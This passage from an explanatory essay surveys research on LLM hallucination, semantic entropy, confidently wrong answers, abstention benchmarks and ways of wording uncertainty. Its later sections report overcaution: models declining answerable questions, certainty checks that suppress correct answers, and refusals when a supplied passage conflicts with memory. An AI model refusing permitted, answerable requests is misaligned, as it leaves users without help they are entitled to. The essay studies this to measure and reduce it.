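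The difficulty is that two answers can share a meaning without sharing a word. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, handled this by grouping answers that entail each other, then measuring how widely the samples spread across the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) × log p(group)

Suppose a model is asked ten times which manager signs off refunds. It answers Clark four times, in various phrasings, Patel three times, Jones twice and Silva once. The semantic entropy of these answers is 1.28 with natural logarithms, a clear sign of guessing. If all ten answers had been Clark, it would be 0.

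Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Ordinary entropy, which treats each phrasing as a different answer, reached 0.691. The grouping can go wrong, as when it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and greatly overstated the uncertainty. For long answers, the method has to extract each claim, generate questions that the claim would answer, and sample several answers to each question, which multiplies the computation needed.

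Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors and say that it doesn't catch consistent ones. Memory override can cause either kind. If the handbook page and the model's memory have similar influence on the answer, so that "30 days" has a 62% chance and "45 days" 38%, the entropy is 0.66, near the maximum of 0.69 for two answers, and the system can raise a warning. If memory has much more influence, all ten samples give "30 days" and the entropy is 0. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives a real case in which all five samples gave the same wrong answer, so a majority vote would have chosen it too.

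Confident errors are not rare, even on questions a model can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model reliably answered correctly, then asked them again in a slightly different setting, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and some of the answers became wrong. In between 10% and 40% of these errors, the model's certainty was above the level that best separated right answers from wrong ones, whether measured by token probability or by semantic entropy. The confident errors also tended to recur across prompts. For Llama on TriviaQA, the sets of confident errors from two different prompts overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of errors.

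Instruction training made the errors more confident. In the base version of Mistral 7B, about a fifth of the errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, while in the instruction-trained version about a fifth had 0.9 or more. *HACK* (2025) reports even more confident errors when the samples are less random, so changing the sampling settings does not solve the problem either. Because these tests used models of up to 27 billion parameters without documents, they show that a model can be confidently wrong about something it knows, but not how often that happens when the prompt includes a handbook page.

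### Do models know when to abstain?

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measured abstention with 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models had no documents or search, and the prompt told them that abstaining was better than giving a wrong answer. With c correct answers, i incorrect, p partly correct and a abstentions, the benchmark reports two figures:

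index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The second figure is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly, including refusals. In November 2025 only three of 36 models had an index above zero, so a program that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

The current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has Claude Fable 5.2 in first place with an index of 67. An earlier version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. The published scores imply roughly this breakdown:

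| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

The rise since 2025 is very large, and the newer question set isn't easier, since it dropped questions that most models could answer. But the improvement is mainly in knowledge. When Fable 5.2 doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time, slightly more often than Claude 4.1 Opus did a year earlier.

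Gemini 4 Carbon is far more cautious, with a hallucination rate of 4%. It can't have answered more than about 65% of the questions correctly, because that would have put it in the top three on the index. The index subtracts one point for a wrong answer. If it subtracted three, Fable 5.2 would drop to 43, and Carbon could well overtake it. But the hallucination rate is misleading by itself, because a model can lower it just by refusing to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate.

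Training models to reason has often made them worse at abstaining, or declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions with no good answer, such as those with false premises or missing details. Reasoning training reduced abstention performance by 24% on average, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signals in reasoning models that distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems, even though the models went on to answer both.

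Reasoning usually made Qwen models answer more often without evidence on PFaithBench, but Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3.5-9B. On the AA-Omniscience leaderboard, raising Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from high to maximum increases correct answers from 77% to 79% without increasing wrong ones. The behavior rewarded in a model's training probably matters more than whether it reasons.

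### Wording the uncertainty

An assistant doesn't have to choose between a flat answer and a refusal. These wordings would suit different versions of the refund problem:

| Situation | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| The handbook settles the question | "The current handbook gives customers 45 days (page 12)." |
| Two documents disagree | "The current handbook gives 45 days and the website gives 30. The handbook is newer, so go by 45." |
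| The handbook doesn't cover it | "The handbook doesn't mention delivery charges. The manager may know." |
| The page may contain a misprint | "Probably 45 days, with about an 80% chance. Check with the manager before turning a customer away." |

The second wording follows the format in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), where the answer states what each source gives and then chooses one. Choosing requires outside information, such as the documents' dates or how often they have been right.

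A percentage is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning about 80% of the answers marked "80%" are right. Developers can ask the model for a number. Chen, Chen and colleagues got better results from numerical ratings than from yes-or-no ones, and better still from averaging five ratings. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help. For the handbook, it would be sounder to base the percentage on how many past pages contained errors, because a model whose memory firmly favours 30 days may report high confidence in it every time.

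These trials didn't test how readers respond to such statements. *I Don't Know* (2026) aims for "appropriate trust", but its experiment counted the system's answers instead of readers' decisions. Mulakkayala and colleagues didn't measure whether people found the repaired answers useful. A proper test would give some people plain answers and others hedged ones, with a known mix of right and wrong. It would then count how often each group acted on a wrong answer and how often it rejected a right one. A warning that made people equally suspicious of right and wrong answers would lower their trust without improving their judgment.

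### The price of refusing

When a model declines to answer, the user loses time looking elsewhere, even if declining prevents an error. Suppose a store employee asks a model whether to accept a return. Asking the manager instead takes five minutes, and sorting out a wrongly refused return takes an hour. The model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds 1 − 5/60, or about 92%, so if it is 80% likely to be right, it should send the employee to the manager. If the mistake took only fifteen minutes to fix, the threshold would be 67%, and sending the employee to the manager in the same case would waste time.

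Methods that add caution often also add it where it isn't needed. In *I Don't Know*, adding one certainty check to a GPT-based system reduced its confident answers from 22 to 12 out of 30 questions when it had relevant documents. With incomplete documents, the number fell more sharply, from 19 to 6, so the check did respond to missing evidence. In 720 runs, the added checks never replaced an answer with a different one, so they could make the system more careful but couldn't correct its mistakes.

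Models also refuse to answer unnecessarily when a passage conflicts with their memory. On the PFaithBench questions that come with both a true and a false passage, 38 of the 39 model configurations declined more often when the passage was false. Qwen3-8B with reasoning off declined 14% of the questions with true passages and 46% with false ones, and Phi-4 declined 8% and 24%. An assistant that reads "45 days" on the handbook page and replies that it doesn't know may therefore be showing a milder form of memory override, which a benchmark that counts only wrong answers would miss.
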